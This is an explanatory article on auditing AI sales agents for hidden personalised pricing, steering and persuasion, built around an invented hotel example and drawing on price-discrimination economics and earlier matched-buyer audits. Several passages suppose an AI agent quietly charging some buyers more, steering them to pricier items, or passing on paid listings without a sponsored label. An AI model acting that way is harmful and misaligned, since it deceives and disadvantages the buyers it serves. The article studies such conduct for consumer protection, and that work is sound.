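# Auditing AI sales agents for hidden personalised pricing and steering

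## What AI sales agents are and how they could treat buyers differently

An AI sales agent is a conversational AI system that recommends products, quotes prices or bargains, and whose operator gains from the sale. Shoppers meet such agents in retailers' apps, general chatbots and the customer-service windows of online marketplaces. A human shop assistant sizes up a customer from clothes and accent, but a sales agent may have the customer's purchase history, device, location and every word typed so far. The operator could use this information to find the customer a better product. It could also charge that customer more or push a more expensive product, and the customer would have no easy way to notice. Auditing an agent means testing for this systematically, by posing as customers or examining the seller's records.

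In an invented example, two people ask a hotel's chat agent for the same double room on the same Friday night. The hotel's usual price for the room is £150. Mira writes from a new, expensive phone and mentions that she is speaking at a conference and that the organisers are paying. Tom writes from an old laptop and mentions that he is comparing three hotels. Each of these details is a cue, meaning information the agent can use to infer something about the buyer.

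### Whom the agent works for

The simplest arrangement is a retailer's own agent, like the one on the hotel's website. The American retailer Walmart runs one called Sparky in its app, on its website and in its stores. *Walmart's AI agent Sparky turns photos of handwritten lists into carts* (Rijo, 2026) describes an example published by Walmart, in which Sparky turns a shopper's list into nine items costing $64.21, tells her that the trash bags she bought before are out of stock, and chooses a brand wherever the list doesn't name one. Walmart says Sparky uses the same "Every Day Low Prices" that customers see elsewhere, so by its account Sparky tailors the selection but not the prices. The department store Macy's has a similar agent, and *Macy's just launched an AI-powered shopping assistant* (Munis, 2026) reports that shoppers who use it spend almost 400% more than those who don't. That difference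 explains the industry's interest, though shoppers who already intended to spend more may also be more likely to use the agent.

A general assistant that earns money from advertising or commission, such as ChatGPT, serves both the shopper and the advertiser. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit which found that ChatGPT shows its ads below the answer, separate from the generated text. The paper itself studies a less visible route, in which assistants call outside services through a standard called the Model Context Protocol and some of those services insert paid items into the results they return. This is still rare, with evidence of ads on 0.57% of the 101,363 open servers examined. But only 9.3% of the ads carried an explicit sponsored label, and the label is only text given to the model, which may not pass it on. If Mira asked such an assistant for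 a hotel, a paid listing could look to her like ordinary advice.

A buyer's personal agent works, at least nominally, for the buyer. One example is OpenAI's Dots, whose partners for its British launch include Tesco, Marks & Spencer, John Lewis and JD Sports, according to Business Quarter's *British retailers explore AI-powered shopping channels* (2026). A personal agent is not a sales agent unless its operator earns something from the purchase, such as a commission from the shop. Even an agent that serves the buyer faithfully can choose only from what the shop supplies. Walmart, for example, decides which products Meta's personal agent, Muse, can pick from, and shoppers cannot see how Walmart ranks them, according to Search Engine Journal's *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It* (2026).

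Finally, a buyer's agent may deal directly with a seller's agent. This already happens in China, where shoppers send Alibaba's assistant Qwen to haggle with shops' customer service. One shopper told 陈 (2026), in *AI砍价”火了！有人砍价成功薅到赠品 也有商家叫苦不迭*, about buying an e-reader that cost 1,700 yuan at the brand's flagship store and 1,359 at an independent shop. Qwen got 9 yuan off and a free screen protector from the independent shop, which was not using AI in the chat. It then cited the lower price to the flagship store, but the store's automated service made no concession. This is a single anecdote, and the automated service may have had no authority to make one. Other buyers have posted larger savings, up to 200 yuan on a floor washer, but Walker (2026), in *Chinese store asks customers to stop repeatedly using AI to negotiate discounts*, notes that nobody has independently confirmed them.

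These arrangements overlap in practice. EMARKETER's *Walmart bets on agentic AI with advertising assistant, Sparky ads* reports that Walmart now sells advertising inside Sparky. A retailer's own agent can therefore also bring in money from brands. Walmart has also put Sparky inside ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, where, according to *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* (Albu, 2026), shoppers log in to their Walmart accounts and pay through Walmart's own system. Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) reports that the cosmetics chain Sephora is bringing its loyalty programme into a ChatGPT app. A shopper can thus start a conversation with one company's agent and finish it with another's, logged in under her own name.

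### How an agent produces a quote

An AI sales agent is a language model plus a harness, following the definition of an agent in *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026). The harness is the ordinary computer code that builds the model's prompts, calls outside tools and processes its answers. Most of the places where the agent could treat Mira and Tom differently are in the harness and the tools.

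When Mira sends her first message, the harness assembles a prompt from the operator's standing instructions ("be friendly, mention breakfast, never go below £130"), any information the hotel's systems provide about her, and the conversation so far. The model may first output a request for information instead of a reply. If so, the harness sends the date and room type to a pricing tool, which returns a number, and to a product catalogue, which returns a list of rooms. It adds both to the prompt, and the model writes its answer to Mira. When she responds, the process repeats with the longer conversation in the prompt.

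The pricing tool can vary the list price, the discount and the fees. If the harness sends it Mira's customer number along with the date, it may return £160, and the model only passes on a price set by someone else's software. The catalogue can vary which rooms appear, their order, and whether breakfast is bundled with them. The model produces the wording and any sense of urgency.

But an operator can also leave some of the commercial decisions to the model. Suppose the pricing tool returns £150 with a floor of £130 for everybody, and the operator tells the agent to use its judgement about discounts. The model might then offer Tom £135 because he sounds ready to leave, and offer Mira nothing because she doesn't. This could happen without anyone at the hotel writing a rule about conference speakers. Experiments are needed to find out whether models really behave this way. If they do, a seller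 could be charging some guests more while honestly denying that it has a policy of doing so.

### Personalised pricing and the things that resemble it

Personalised pricing means setting or adjusting a buyer's price using data about that buyer. Sellers usually do it to bring the price closer to the buyer's willingness to pay, which is the most he or she would pay. It covers discounts and fees as well as list prices. If a hotel shows two guests the same £150 price but gives only one of them 10% off because of what it has inferred about him, it has personalised the price.

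Steering means changing which products the agent shows a buyer or urges them to buy, while each product's price stays the same. Personalised persuasion means fitting the arguments, tone or pressure to the buyer, while the products and prices stay the same. Here are the points where the hotel's agent could treat its two guests differently because of their cues, taken one at a time with everything else equal.

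| Point of difference | Mira | Tom | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| List price | £160 | £150 | Personalised pricing |
| Discount | None | 10% off | Personalised pricing |
| Fees | £15 for late arrival | Late arrival free | Personalised pricing |
| Bundle | Room offered with breakfast | Room offered alone | Steering |
| Products shown | Deluxe rooms only | Standard and deluxe rooms | Steering |
| Order | Deluxe room first | Standard room first | Steering |
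| Wording | "Quiet, ideal before a big talk" | "Our best-value double" | Personalised persuasion |
| Urgency | "Last one at this rate" | No such remark | Personalised persuasion |

The bundle counts as steering only if breakfast costs both guests the same. A seller can also use one method in place of another. A hotel that never varies its prices can still get more money from Mira by persuading her to book a £210 deluxe room, and an auditor who recorded only prices would find no problem.

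Steering is often good service. When 陈 set Qwen to bargain for a robot vacuum cleaner listed at 3,099 yuan, Qwen told the shop that the budget was 2,500. The shop offered coupons and also recommended a lesser model that cost under 2,500. Most shoppers would call that helpful, but it also shows that a stated budget can directly change what a buyer sees. Sellers invite buyers to state their budgets. Walmart (2025), for example, introduced Sparky by promising party plans "highly personalized and coordinated within budget."

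Several ordinary practices also produce different prices for different people. Dynamic pricing changes a price with time, stock or demand. If Mira asks at noon and Tom asks at six, after the hotel has sold four more rooms, Tom may pay more, but so would anyone else who asked at six. In a random price test, the seller assigns prices at random to see how buyers respond, so Mira might see £155 and Tom £145. An open discount goes to anyone who meets a published condition, such as 10% off for joining the hotel's mailing list. The seller doesn't base the price on who the buyer is in any of these cases, but they can look exactly like personalised pricing to the buyer.

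Even these distinctions are not always clear in real shops. The furniture seller Industry West, which Digital Commerce 360 profiled, used a pop-up on its site to offer 20% off to first-time customers who shared an email address, which is an open discount. It also emailed a 20% code to shoppers who had abandoned a basket. This code is harder to classify because every shopper who abandons a basket may get one, but the shop sends it in response to a particular buyer's action and doesn't advertise the condition. The company launched an AI chatbot for everyone else, including people unwilling to share an email address, because it wanted to be flexible on price without running a permanent public sale.

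Bargaining is also hard to classify. Fortune (2024) reported that a London software engineer had talked Nibble, a haggling chatbot, down from £940 to £870 on a mattress. If Nibble would have made the same concessions to anyone who haggled the same way, the discount depended on the haggling and not on the buyer's identity. Such discounts may still divide customers. 徐 (2026), in *AI砍价“薅羊毛”，算法拉扯须有“数字规则*, argues that AI haggling tools create a new price tier, in which people who use them pay less and people who don't know about them pay full price.

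### Why a chat is harder to compare than a web page

Fixed prices are a fairly recent convention. CBS News' *Why AI could end the price tag as we know it* traces them to the 1860s, when John Wanamaker introduced them in his Philadelphia department store. A price tag lets any two customers check that they face the same price, and a web page works nearly as well because they can compare screens. But the hotel's agent quotes Mira a price in a private chat, and that price may not appear on any public page. 陈 found that the robot vacuum shop had perks, including a 20-yuan bonus and 30 days of price protection, that its service staff mentioned only if a customer asked. When the reporter went back the next day and asked in person, without Qwen, the offer was the same. This test covered only one shop and one product, but comparing the offers different askers get for the same request is a sensible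 method.

The News International's *Your AI shopping assistant may be quoting prices stores never posted* (2026) reports that general chatbots nearly always give a figure when asked what something costs, including figures that no store ever posted. If Mira and Tom get different quotes, the difference might therefore come from a made-up figure rather than a decision by the seller.

An agent may also treat buyers differently by chance. A language model typically generates text by drawing each successive word, or piece of a word, from a set of probabilities, so identical messages can get different replies. If Mira sent exactly the same message twice, the agent might mention the deluxe room in only one of its replies. Such differences are noise, because they have nothing to do with who the buyer is. Some noise arises before the model writes anything. When Pouryousef and colleagues repeated identical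 queries to services that return ads, the sets of ads overlapped by 0.938 on average, on a scale where 1 means identical. Changing only the intent of the query, for instance by turning a bare topic into a request to buy, cut the overlap by a further 0.40.

Phrasing alone can alter what a buyer gets, and in a conversation the phrasing keeps changing. The agent asks questions, the buyer answers, and two chats that opened with the same sentence soon have little in common. 孙 (2026), in *商家求顾客不要用AI砍价”上热搜，年轻人玩疯的千问砍价真让他们用爽了吗*, describes a shopper whose Qwen agent named a budget of 350 yuan for a coat priced at 463.9 yuan. The shop first offered 30 yuan off, then 40 after more talk, so the shop's price for that buyer depends on when the buyer stops negotiating.

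Suppose the hotel's agent gives Tom 10% off after he writes that he is comparing three hotels. The hotel may give 10% off to anyone who mentions a competitor, in which case Mira would have got it too if she had mentioned one. Or the agent may have taken Tom's remark, together with his old laptop, as a sign that he would not pay £150. Tom's transcript could read the same either way. To tell the two explanations apart, someone has to send the agent a buyer with the same phone and conference as Mira who also says she is comparing three hotels.

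## Why a seller would personalise prices, and what traces that leaves

If the hotel's agent did take Tom's old laptop and his remark about other hotels as signs that he wouldn't pay £150, the hotel had a good reason to offer him £135. An empty room earns nothing, and £135 is far more than it costs to clean one. The hotel had an equally good reason to offer Mira no discount, because she would probably have paid £150 anyway. Economists call it price discrimination when a seller charges buyers different prices for an identical product and the difference doesn't come from the cost of serving them. The term is neutral and also covers a cinema's student discount.

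### The degrees of price discrimination

*Does everyone have a price?* (Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019) sets out the standard classification, which goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou. Under first-degree price discrimination, each buyer pays the most they are willing to pay. No seller can know that amount precisely, so economists use this case mainly as a benchmark. Under second-degree price discrimination, the price depends on what the buyer picks. A large box of popcorn costs less per gram than a small one, and the cinema needn't know anything about its customers, because they sort themselves by choosing a size. Under third-degree price discrimination, the seller charges different groups different prices, as with discounts for students or children.

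Personalised pricing is usually third-degree price discrimination with very small groups. A hotel that knows a guest's phone, postcode and past bookings can set a price for a few dozen people like her rather than for adults in general. The smaller and better-chosen the groups, the closer the hotel gets to charging each guest the most she would pay.

Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius list three conditions for personalised pricing to work. The seller must be able to tell buyers apart, must have enough market power to charge more than cost, and must be able to stop buyers who get a low price from reselling to the others. Hotel rooms and airline tickets easily meet the resale condition. Conversation mostly helps with the first condition, because buyers volunteer so much about themselves.

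Haggling is another way to find out what someone would pay. If a seller of headphones opens at $100, a buyer who values them at $60 will refuse. But a buyer who values them at $100 may also refuse, hoping for a better offer, so the seller learns little from one refusal. The seller can learn more by lowering the price slowly, because people who badly want the product or dislike haggling tend to give in first. This is expensive with a human salesperson, but an AI agent can keep haggling for almost nothing. Buyers who send their own agents can still face personalised prices. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) points out that a buyer must describe something about themselves for a shopping agent to be useful, and a seller who can estimate willingness to pay can then set a personalised price.

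### What the seller gains

Suppose headphones cost a seller $40 a pair and 100 people might each buy one pair. Some value the headphones at $100 and the rest at $60. A buyer keeps the difference between that value and the price, which economists call consumer surplus.

| Buyers | Price | Pairs sold | Seller's profit | Buyers keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 high, 50 low | $100 for all | 50 | $3,000 | $0 |
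| 50 high, 50 low | $60 for all | 100 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| 50 high, 50 low | Personalised | 100 | $4,000 | $0 |
| 30 high, 70 low | $100 for all | 30 | $1,800 | $0 |
| 30 high, 70 low | $60 for all | 100 | $2,000 | $1,200 |
| 30 high, 70 low | Personalised | 100 | $3,200 | $0 |

With 50 buyers of each kind, the most profitable single price is $100. The seller makes $60 on each of 50 pairs, and the other 50 people go without headphones, even though they value them at more than they cost to make. With personalised prices, the seller can offer those people $60 while still charging everyone else $100. Profit rises by $1,000, all of it from new sales, and nobody pays more than before.

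With 30 high-value and 70 low-value buyers, the best single price is $60. Everyone buys at that price, and each of the 30 high-value buyers pays $40 less than they would have been willing to. If the seller can identify those 30 and charge them $100, it gains $1,200 at their expense without selling any more pairs.

In both markets, the seller quotes $100 to some people and $60 to others. An auditor who collects those quotes has found personalised pricing, but can't tell from them whether it has harmed anyone. That depends on the price the seller would otherwise have charged everybody.

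### What happens when the seller's data are imperfect

Real sellers can only sort buyers roughly, and rough sorting can have very different results from perfect sorting. In *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015) worked out all the ways a monopolist and its buyers could split the gains from trade, depending on how the buyers are divided into groups. Only three limits apply. Buyers can't end up worse off than if they hadn't bought, because they can refuse to buy. The seller can't earn less than it would from the best single price, because it could always charge everyone that price. And the two together can't gain more than the total from selling to everyone who values the product above its cost. Every split within those limits is possible under some grouping of the buyers.

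In the market with 50 buyers of each kind, the seller must get at least $3,000 and the total can't exceed $4,000, so buyers could keep anything from nothing to $1,000. They could get the full $1,000 if buyers were grouped using a method that Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2013) give in an earlier version of the paper. Suppose the seller's data put all 50 low-value buyers in a group with 25 of the high-value buyers. If the seller charges this group $60, it makes $20 on each of 75 people, or $1,500. If it charges $100, it makes $60 on each of 25 people, also $1,500. The seller is therefore willing to charge $60, and would strictly prefer to if the group had one fewer high-value buyer. The other 25 high-value buyers pay $100. The seller makes $3,000 as before, everyone gets headphones, and the 25 high-value buyers who pay $60 keep $40 each.

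Imperfect data can also help the seller while hurting buyers as a whole. In the market with 30 high-value buyers, suppose the data put all 30 in one group with 59 of the low-value buyers. The seller's profit from this group is $1,800 at a price of $100 and $1,780 at $60, so it charges $100 and the 59 don't buy. It sells to the remaining 11 at $60. Its total profit is $2,020, only $20 more than under a single price, while buyers lose the whole $1,200 they gained under that price. No grouping in this market can make buyers as a whole better off than the single price does, because charging everyone $60 already gives them the most they could get.

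Kuwahara (2026), in *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'*, found an error in a secondary proposition of the 2015 paper, about whether one fixed price per group is always enough, but the main result stands. The main result's practical weakness is that it shows what could happen, not what sellers will do. A seller choosing its own groups would pick the most profitable ones, and the grouping that gives buyers $1,000 earns the seller nothing extra. Someone has to test a real company to learn which outcome it produces.

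### A field experiment with real prices

*Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2022) describes a pricing experiment at ZipRecruiter, an online recruitment service that charged small employers $99 a month. In August and September 2015, 7,867 prospective customers reached its payment page, and each got one of ten prices at random, from $19 to $399. Demand was surprisingly insensitive to price, with 24% signing up at $99 and 11% at $399.

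Each business had already answered registration questions on topics such as its state, the type of job and the benefits it offered. The researchers turned twelve of these answers into 133 variables and used machine learning to estimate how each business would respond to price. They estimated that the best single price was $327 and that the best personalised prices ranged from $126 to $6,292, with a median of $277. They expected revenue per prospective customer to rise from $25.09 at the old price of $99 to $39.01 at $327, and to $46.57 with personalised prices, which is 19% more than at the best single price and 86% more than at the old one. An extra customer costs ZipRecruiter almost nothing to serve, so revenue is close to profit, and differences in cost can't explain why one business should pay $126 and another thousands.

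A second experiment, that October and November, tested the predictions on new customers. ZipRecruiter charged some of them $99, some $249, and the rest a personalised price capped at $499. Average revenue per prospective customer was $22.57, $37.79 and $41.59 respectively. Personalised prices earned about 10% more than the $249 price, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.069). The 19% figure is a model's prediction for uncapped prices that ZipRecruiter never charged. Most of the 86% comes from $99 being much too low for everybody.

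The effect on buyers depends heavily on which single price the personalised prices are compared with. Compared with $327, 63% of businesses got a lower price, but total consumer surplus fell by 25% because the minority who paid more lost more than the others gained. With personalised prices capped at $499, surplus fell by only 2%. But ZipRecruiter's actual single price in the second experiment was $249, and the capped prices cut surplus by 11% compared with that. Without the cap, every business in the sample would have been charged more than the original $99.

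Dubé and Misra also repeated the calculation for 62 combinations of the customer data. Every combination left buyers as a whole with less surplus than the $327 price did, and the best preserved 87% of what they had at that price. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris had proved that some grouping could help buyers, but none of the groupings available to this company would have. Using less data did not always reduce the harm, since buyers did worse when the model used only the benefits a business offered than when it also used the type of company and the number of vacancies.

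### Who gains and who pays

The usual defence of personalised pricing is that it helps people with less money. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade body with an obvious interest in the matter, argues that in practice stores give discounts to price-sensitive customers to avoid losing them, and that these customers often have lower incomes. It adds that many stores unsure of the most a customer would pay deliberately charge less than their best guess. The defence depends on this last claim, because the low-value buyers in the headphones example pay exactly what the headphones are worth to them, and would be better off only if the seller charged less.

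Dubé and Misra's results give the defence some support. Small companies and those hiring part-time staff were the most likely to get a price below $327, while larger companies offering full-time jobs with good benefits were the most likely to pay more. Someone who cares more about gains to small companies than about equal losses to large ones could reasonably prefer the personalised prices. But these were businesses buying a recruitment service, so the results are weak evidence about families buying something like a fridge.

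The defence's weak point is that being poor is different from being price-sensitive. A buyer with little money and only one shop nearby may have to pay what that shop asks. The American office-supply chain Staples gave lower online prices to people close to competing stores, and *Personalised Pricing* (2025) uses this as an example of how poorer customers can pay more as a by-product of a seller's pricing. Staples could have caused this without knowing or considering anyone's income.

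Competition also changes what a seller can charge. Suppose Mira values the hotel's room at £200 and a rival's at £170, and each room costs £40 to provide. If both hotels know this, the rival will go as low as £40 to win her, which would leave her £130 better off. Her preferred hotel has to leave her at least as well off, so it can charge at most £70, which is its cost plus the £30 by which she prefers it. Her wealth now affects the price only if it changes that £30 difference.

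*Personalized Pricing and Competition* (Rhodes and Zhou, 2024) analyses this kind of competition in general. When nearly everyone would buy from some seller anyway, personalised pricing tends to lower profits and leave buyers better off overall, though people with a strong preference for one product pay more. When costs are high or there are few sellers, so that many people would otherwise not buy, the effect can reverse. Buyers can also do worse when only some firms have the data than when all or none do. A large retailer whose agent has years of purchase history, competing with rivals that have none, seems worryingly close to that last case.

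Buyers dislike personalised pricing. When Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius surveyed 1,233 Dutch adults in 2016, more than 80% found online price discrimination unacceptable and unfair, and more than 72% favoured a ban. Around 65% still objected when it was described as a discount. In a second survey, 77% firmly rejected the idea of a hotel site charging more to people with Apple computers. ZipRecruiter's managers wouldn't charge more than $499, partly because they feared losing goodwill. A seller with this worry can give up personalised pricing or make it harder to see. Rhodes and Zhou note that firms often send personalised prices as discounts by email or app.

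Buyers who suspect personalised pricing also have a reason to hide information, but hiding it can get them worse service. A business that lied to ZipRecruiter about its vacancies would have got worse matches from the service's résumé search. Mira could avoid mentioning her conference, but then the agent might not offer her a quiet room. Ichihashi (2019), in *Online Privacy and Information Disclosure by Consumers*, modelled this trade-off and found that buyers may withhold information about which product suits them best in order to keep prices down. They then sometimes get a poorer recommendation, which benefits no one.

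### When steering replaces personalised prices

Ichihashi's model also suggests why a seller might choose not to personalise prices. A car buyer who tells a salesperson which car he loves will get a better recommendation but a worse deal. If the dealer promises fixed prices, the buyer can speak freely. The dealer can then find him the car he values most, and can charge fairly high prices for every car because the recommendations are so good. In the model, this promise leaves the seller better off and the buyer worse off, because the buyer can no longer push the price down by keeping quiet. Uniform prices could therefore be more profitable for a seller using an AI sales agent, which works better the more people tell it.

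Public prices also constrain personalised pricing. In the model in *How Do Digital Advertising Auctions Impact Product Prices?* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Wu, 2024), shoppers on a platform can look up each seller's ordinary price elsewhere, so sellers can personalise prices only by offering discounts. But sellers respond by raising their ordinary prices, which gives them more room to discount selectively. Even if an auditor finds that nobody pays more than the ordinary price, personalisation may have raised that price.

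If discounts are also easy to compare, the seller can leave prices alone and vary which products each buyer sees. Suppose the headphones seller also has a $100 model that costs it $55. It makes $45 on this model and $20 on the $60 one, so it gains $25 whenever the agent persuades someone to buy the $100 pair instead of the $60 pair. *Data, Competition, and Digital Platforms* (Bergemann and Bonatti, 2023) describes price discrimination on digital platforms as rare. It describes targeted recommendations as a form of steering, in which the platform offers better and more expensive goods to buyers it takes to be high-value.

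Those buyers may well prefer the better goods. Steering is more concerning when the products hardly differ. *Towards more effective consumer steering via network analysis* (Arpetti and Iovanella, 2019) describes a seller that hides a perfect substitute and nudges the buyer towards a more expensive equivalent. If a shop sells the same kettle under two brand names at £30 and £45, and its agent shows some customers only the £45 one, those customers pay £15 more, which is effectively personalised pricing.

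Even an operator that sets no prices has a reason to steer customers if it earns commission. On a £150 booking, it would earn £7.50 from a hotel that pays 5% and £22.50 from one that pays 15%. Its assistant might push the second hotel on everybody, which would be a conflict of interest but not personalised steering. The steering would be personalised if the assistant pushed harder with people who seemed unlikely to check.

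### Predictions an auditor can test

An auditor can use economics to predict how a seller that prices by willingness to pay will respond to particular cues. The auditor can then compare this with a cost-based seller, which adds the same margin to the cost of serving each buyer, regardless of what the buyer might pay.

| What changes about the test buyer | Seller pricing by willingness to pay | Cost-based seller |
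|---|---|---|
| Signs of wealth | Higher quote | Same quote if the service is the same |
| Signs of urgency | Higher quote | Higher only if speed costs more |
| Mention of a rival's lower price | Lower quote | Same quote |
| Signs of wealth, with the same stated needs | More recommendations of high-margin products | Same recommendations |

*Repairing the Damage* (Busse, Israeli and Zettelmeyer, 2013) found that car repair shops gave higher quotes to callers who said they expected a higher price. Women got higher quotes than men when callers seemed not to know the market price, but the difference disappeared when callers named a price they expected. An auditor who gives every test buyer a price to mention could therefore miss such a difference.

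The wealth prediction separates the two sellers only if the cost is equal for both buyers. A wealthier postcode may be further from the warehouse and so cost more to deliver to. In insurance and lending, facts about the buyer change the expected cost itself, which is why Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius don't count the resulting price differences as price discrimination. Urgency is even harder to interpret. If Mira needs the room tonight and the hotel has to call in a cleaner, a cost-based seller would charge her more too. To separate urgency from cost, an auditor can have two buyers ask for the same room on the same date at the same moment, with only one of them saying that she is desperate.

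A quote that drops after the customer mentions a rival is good evidence that the seller isn't simply adding a margin to cost, since the rival's price doesn't change what a room costs to clean. As with Tom's 10% off, the drop points to personalised pricing only if Mira makes the same remark and gets a different reduction. The calculation with two hotels also implies that a similar hotel next door should bring the price down further than a hostel across town.

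The price differences may be small and still matter a great deal to the seller. In *How the Internet Lowers Prices*, Zettelmeyer, Scott Morton and Silva-Risso found that online information and referrals together cut the prices of new cars by 1.5%, which was 22% of the dealer's average gross margin on a car. On Mira's £150 room, 1.5% is £2.25, which an auditor could easily mistake for noise.

Recommendations are the hardest to interpret. A cost-based seller that adds 30% to everything makes more money on a deluxe room than on a standard one, so it too has a reason to recommend deluxe rooms to everyone. An honest agent may also show Mira a more expensive room because she asked for somewhere quiet. Both test buyers must therefore state the same needs and budget, then ask for the cheapest room that meets them. If the agent names the standard room to Tom and the deluxe room to Mira, neither her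 needs nor the cost of the rooms can explain the difference.

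## What earlier audits of shops and salespeople did and found

Researchers sent matched buyers to sellers long before AI sales agents existed. The closest precedent is a study of car dealers, because a dealer, like the hotel's agent, quotes a price in a private conversation and can change it with every reply. For *Race and Gender Discrimination in Bargaining for a New Car*, Ayres and Siegelman (1995) trained 38 people to bargain the same way and sent them to 153 dealerships in the Chicago area. They compared the offers that white men, white women, black women and black men received.

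### Bargaining from a script

Two testers visited each dealership, usually within a few days of each other, and bargained for the same model of car. One was always a white man. The researchers chose the dealerships, the testers and the order of the visits at random. All the testers were aged 28 to 32, had three or four years of education after school, wore similar clothes and drove similar rented cars. They told the dealer early on that they didn't need a loan, which removed the risk of default as a reason to charge more. None of them knew that a second tester would visit or that the study was about discrimination, so they were less likely to produce the expected result unconsciously.

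The script consisted largely of rules, because nobody could write out the whole conversation in advance. A tester settled on one car and waited for the dealer to make an offer, asking for one if none came within five minutes. Five minutes after the offer, the tester bid the researchers' estimate of the dealer's cost for the car. The tester then followed one of two formulas. At some dealerships, each new bid was halfway between the two sides' last figures, so a tester who had bid $10,000 and heard $12,000 would bid $11,000. At others, each bid closed a fifth of the gap between the tester's last bid and the sticker price, whatever the dealer had conceded. The visit ended without a purchase when the dealer accepted a bid or refused to continue.

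The table shows how far the dealers' average offers were above the estimated cost of the car.

| Testers | Visits | First offer, above cost | Final offer, above cost | Fall during bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 white men | 153 | $1,019 | $564 | 45% |
| 7 white women | 53 | $1,127 | $657 | 42% |
| 8 black women | 60 | $1,337 | $975 | 27% |
| 5 black men | 40 | $1,954 | $1,665 | 15% |

Dealers' final offers to black men were about $1,100 higher than those to white men, and their final offers to black women were about $410 higher. Both differences were statistically significant, but the $92 difference for white women was not. In 43.5% of pairs, the first offer to the white man was better than the final offer to the other tester, which took an average of 45 minutes to reach. In 15% of the pairs that included a black man, he did at least as well as the white man, so an auditor who visited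 only one of those dealerships would have found no discrimination against black men.

The main objection is that Ayres and Siegelman could assign testers to dealerships at random but couldn't assign race at random. *Race effects on eBay* (2015) points out that behaviour or demeanour correlated with race might explain such results. Ayres and Siegelman found little sign that offers depended on which individual was bargaining, but that check can't detect a difference in manner that all the black testers shared. The first offers are better evidence against the objection, because dealers made them before the testers had said much. For black men, $935 of the final $1,101 difference was already present in those first offers.

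The larger study also had only five black male testers. *Further Evidence of Discrimination* (Ayres, 1995) reports an earlier Chicago test in which dealers asked black women for more than three times the markup they asked of white men, and black men for more than twice the white men's markup. In the larger study, dealers quoted black men the highest markups. The evidence that dealers quoted black testers higher prices is therefore stronger than the evidence about which group got the highest quotes.

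Records of actual sales show a much smaller difference. In *Consumer Information and Price Discrimination*, Scott Morton, Zettelmeyer and Silva-Risso found that black and Hispanic buyers who bought offline paid about 2% more than others. Differences in income, education and the difficulty of shopping around explained 65% of that gap, and the researchers found no evidence that sellers used race to guess what a buyer would pay (statistical discrimination). The two results are compatible because the testers all bargained identically, while real buyers can choose their dealer, haggle harder or walk away from a bad offer, and sales records include only accepted offers. An audit measures how a seller treats a particular kind of buyer, and may not show what such buyers end up paying.

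Why the dealers did this is much less clear. Some evidence suggests that they were estimating willingness to pay. They were more than 2.5 times as likely to ask how a tester had got to the dealership when the tester wasn't a white man, and the answer helps to show whether a buyer can easily shop elsewhere. They also opened at the full sticker price with 29% of the other testers, compared with 9% of the white men. But black testers got no better offers in the suburbs, even though travelling that far should have shown that they were willing to shop around. Salespeople made openly hostile remarks about race or sex in about 4% of tests. Ayres and Siegelman concluded that the data didn't strongly support any single explanation. An outside audit of an AI agent could easily have the same problem, finding good evidence of unequal prices but little evidence of the reason.

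### Sixteen websites and the first twin controls

In 2000, Amazon was found to be charging customers different prices for the same item. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius cite both a BBC News report headlined "Amazon's old customers 'pay more'" and Amazon's statement about "random price testing". A customer who compared prices with a friend couldn't have told which account was right. Later, the travel site Orbitz steered Mac users in some locations towards more expensive hotels by moving those hotels up the search results, but stopped after a month.

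In *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites* (2014), Hannak, Soeller and colleagues looked for both practices on 16 large American sites. Ten were general retailers, such as Walmart and Home Depot, and six sold hotel rooms, car hire or both. The researchers chose 20 searches for each site, such as "pillows" for the department store JCPenney or a four-night stay in Miami for a hotel site.

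The researchers first recruited 300 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them a dollar each. A hundred took part in each of three experiments, on retailers, hotels and rental cars. Each person's browser ran the searches automatically, with whatever cookies it had already collected, and sent them through a computer that the researchers controlled. For each search, this computer sent the same search from two browsers with no cookies, so that all three requests reached the shop at the same time and from the same internet address.

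The second clean browser is the twin control. It was identical to the first, so any difference between their results was noise, perhaps because a room had just sold or because the requests had reached different data centres. If 1% of prices differ between the twins and 3% differ between the recruited user and one of the twins, noise accounts for about one percentage point, and the other two need some other explanation. The team adapted this method from earlier research on web search. It gives a rate but can't show that any particular difference is personalisation.

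On most sites, fewer than 0.5% of products had inconsistent prices, but the researchers found signs of personalisation on four general retail sites and five travel sites. Where prices differed, the recruited users saw higher prices on average than the clean browsers. One user saw a hotel at $633 while both clean browsers showed it at $565. Some users got unusual results on several sites, which suggests that the sites were responding to something those users had in common. The researchers couldn't identify it because real people differ in too many ways at once.

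The researchers built sets of fake accounts, varying one feature at a time: the browser, the operating system, whether the account was logged in, or its history of clicks and purchases. Each set also included two identical accounts. To create purchase histories cheaply, the researchers made hotel reservations that required no advance payment. Each night for a week, they used one account to book the most expensive room they found and another to book the cheapest, at average prices of $329 and $108. They later cancelled all the bookings.

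These accounts produced specific findings on seven sites:

| Site | What triggered a difference | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaptickets and Orbitz | Logging in | About 5% of hotels had different prices, on average $12 lower |
| Travelocity | Using an iPhone or iPad | About 5% of hotels were roughly $15 cheaper |
| Home Depot | Using a phone | More expensive products in the results; on Android, about 6% of prices also differed, by 41 cents on average |
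| Priceline | Clicking on or booking cheap rooms | Hotels appeared in a different order, unrelated to price |
| Expedia and Hotels.com | Random assignment | Some users saw more expensive hotels near the top |

On Expedia, the twin accounts never got matching results, while some accounts that should have differed matched perfectly day after day. The researchers suspected an A/B test, in which a site randomly divides visitors into groups and shows each group a different version. To check, they had one account delete its cookies after every search, so that Expedia would treat it as a new visitor each time. The account got one set of results 62% of the time, a second 21% and a third 9%. Expedia was assigning visitors to groups at random and using cookies to keep them there. Random assignment also meant that the two clean browsers in the experiment with recruited users rarely agreed with each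 other, so that experiment couldn't show whether Expedia or Hotels.com personalised hotel results.

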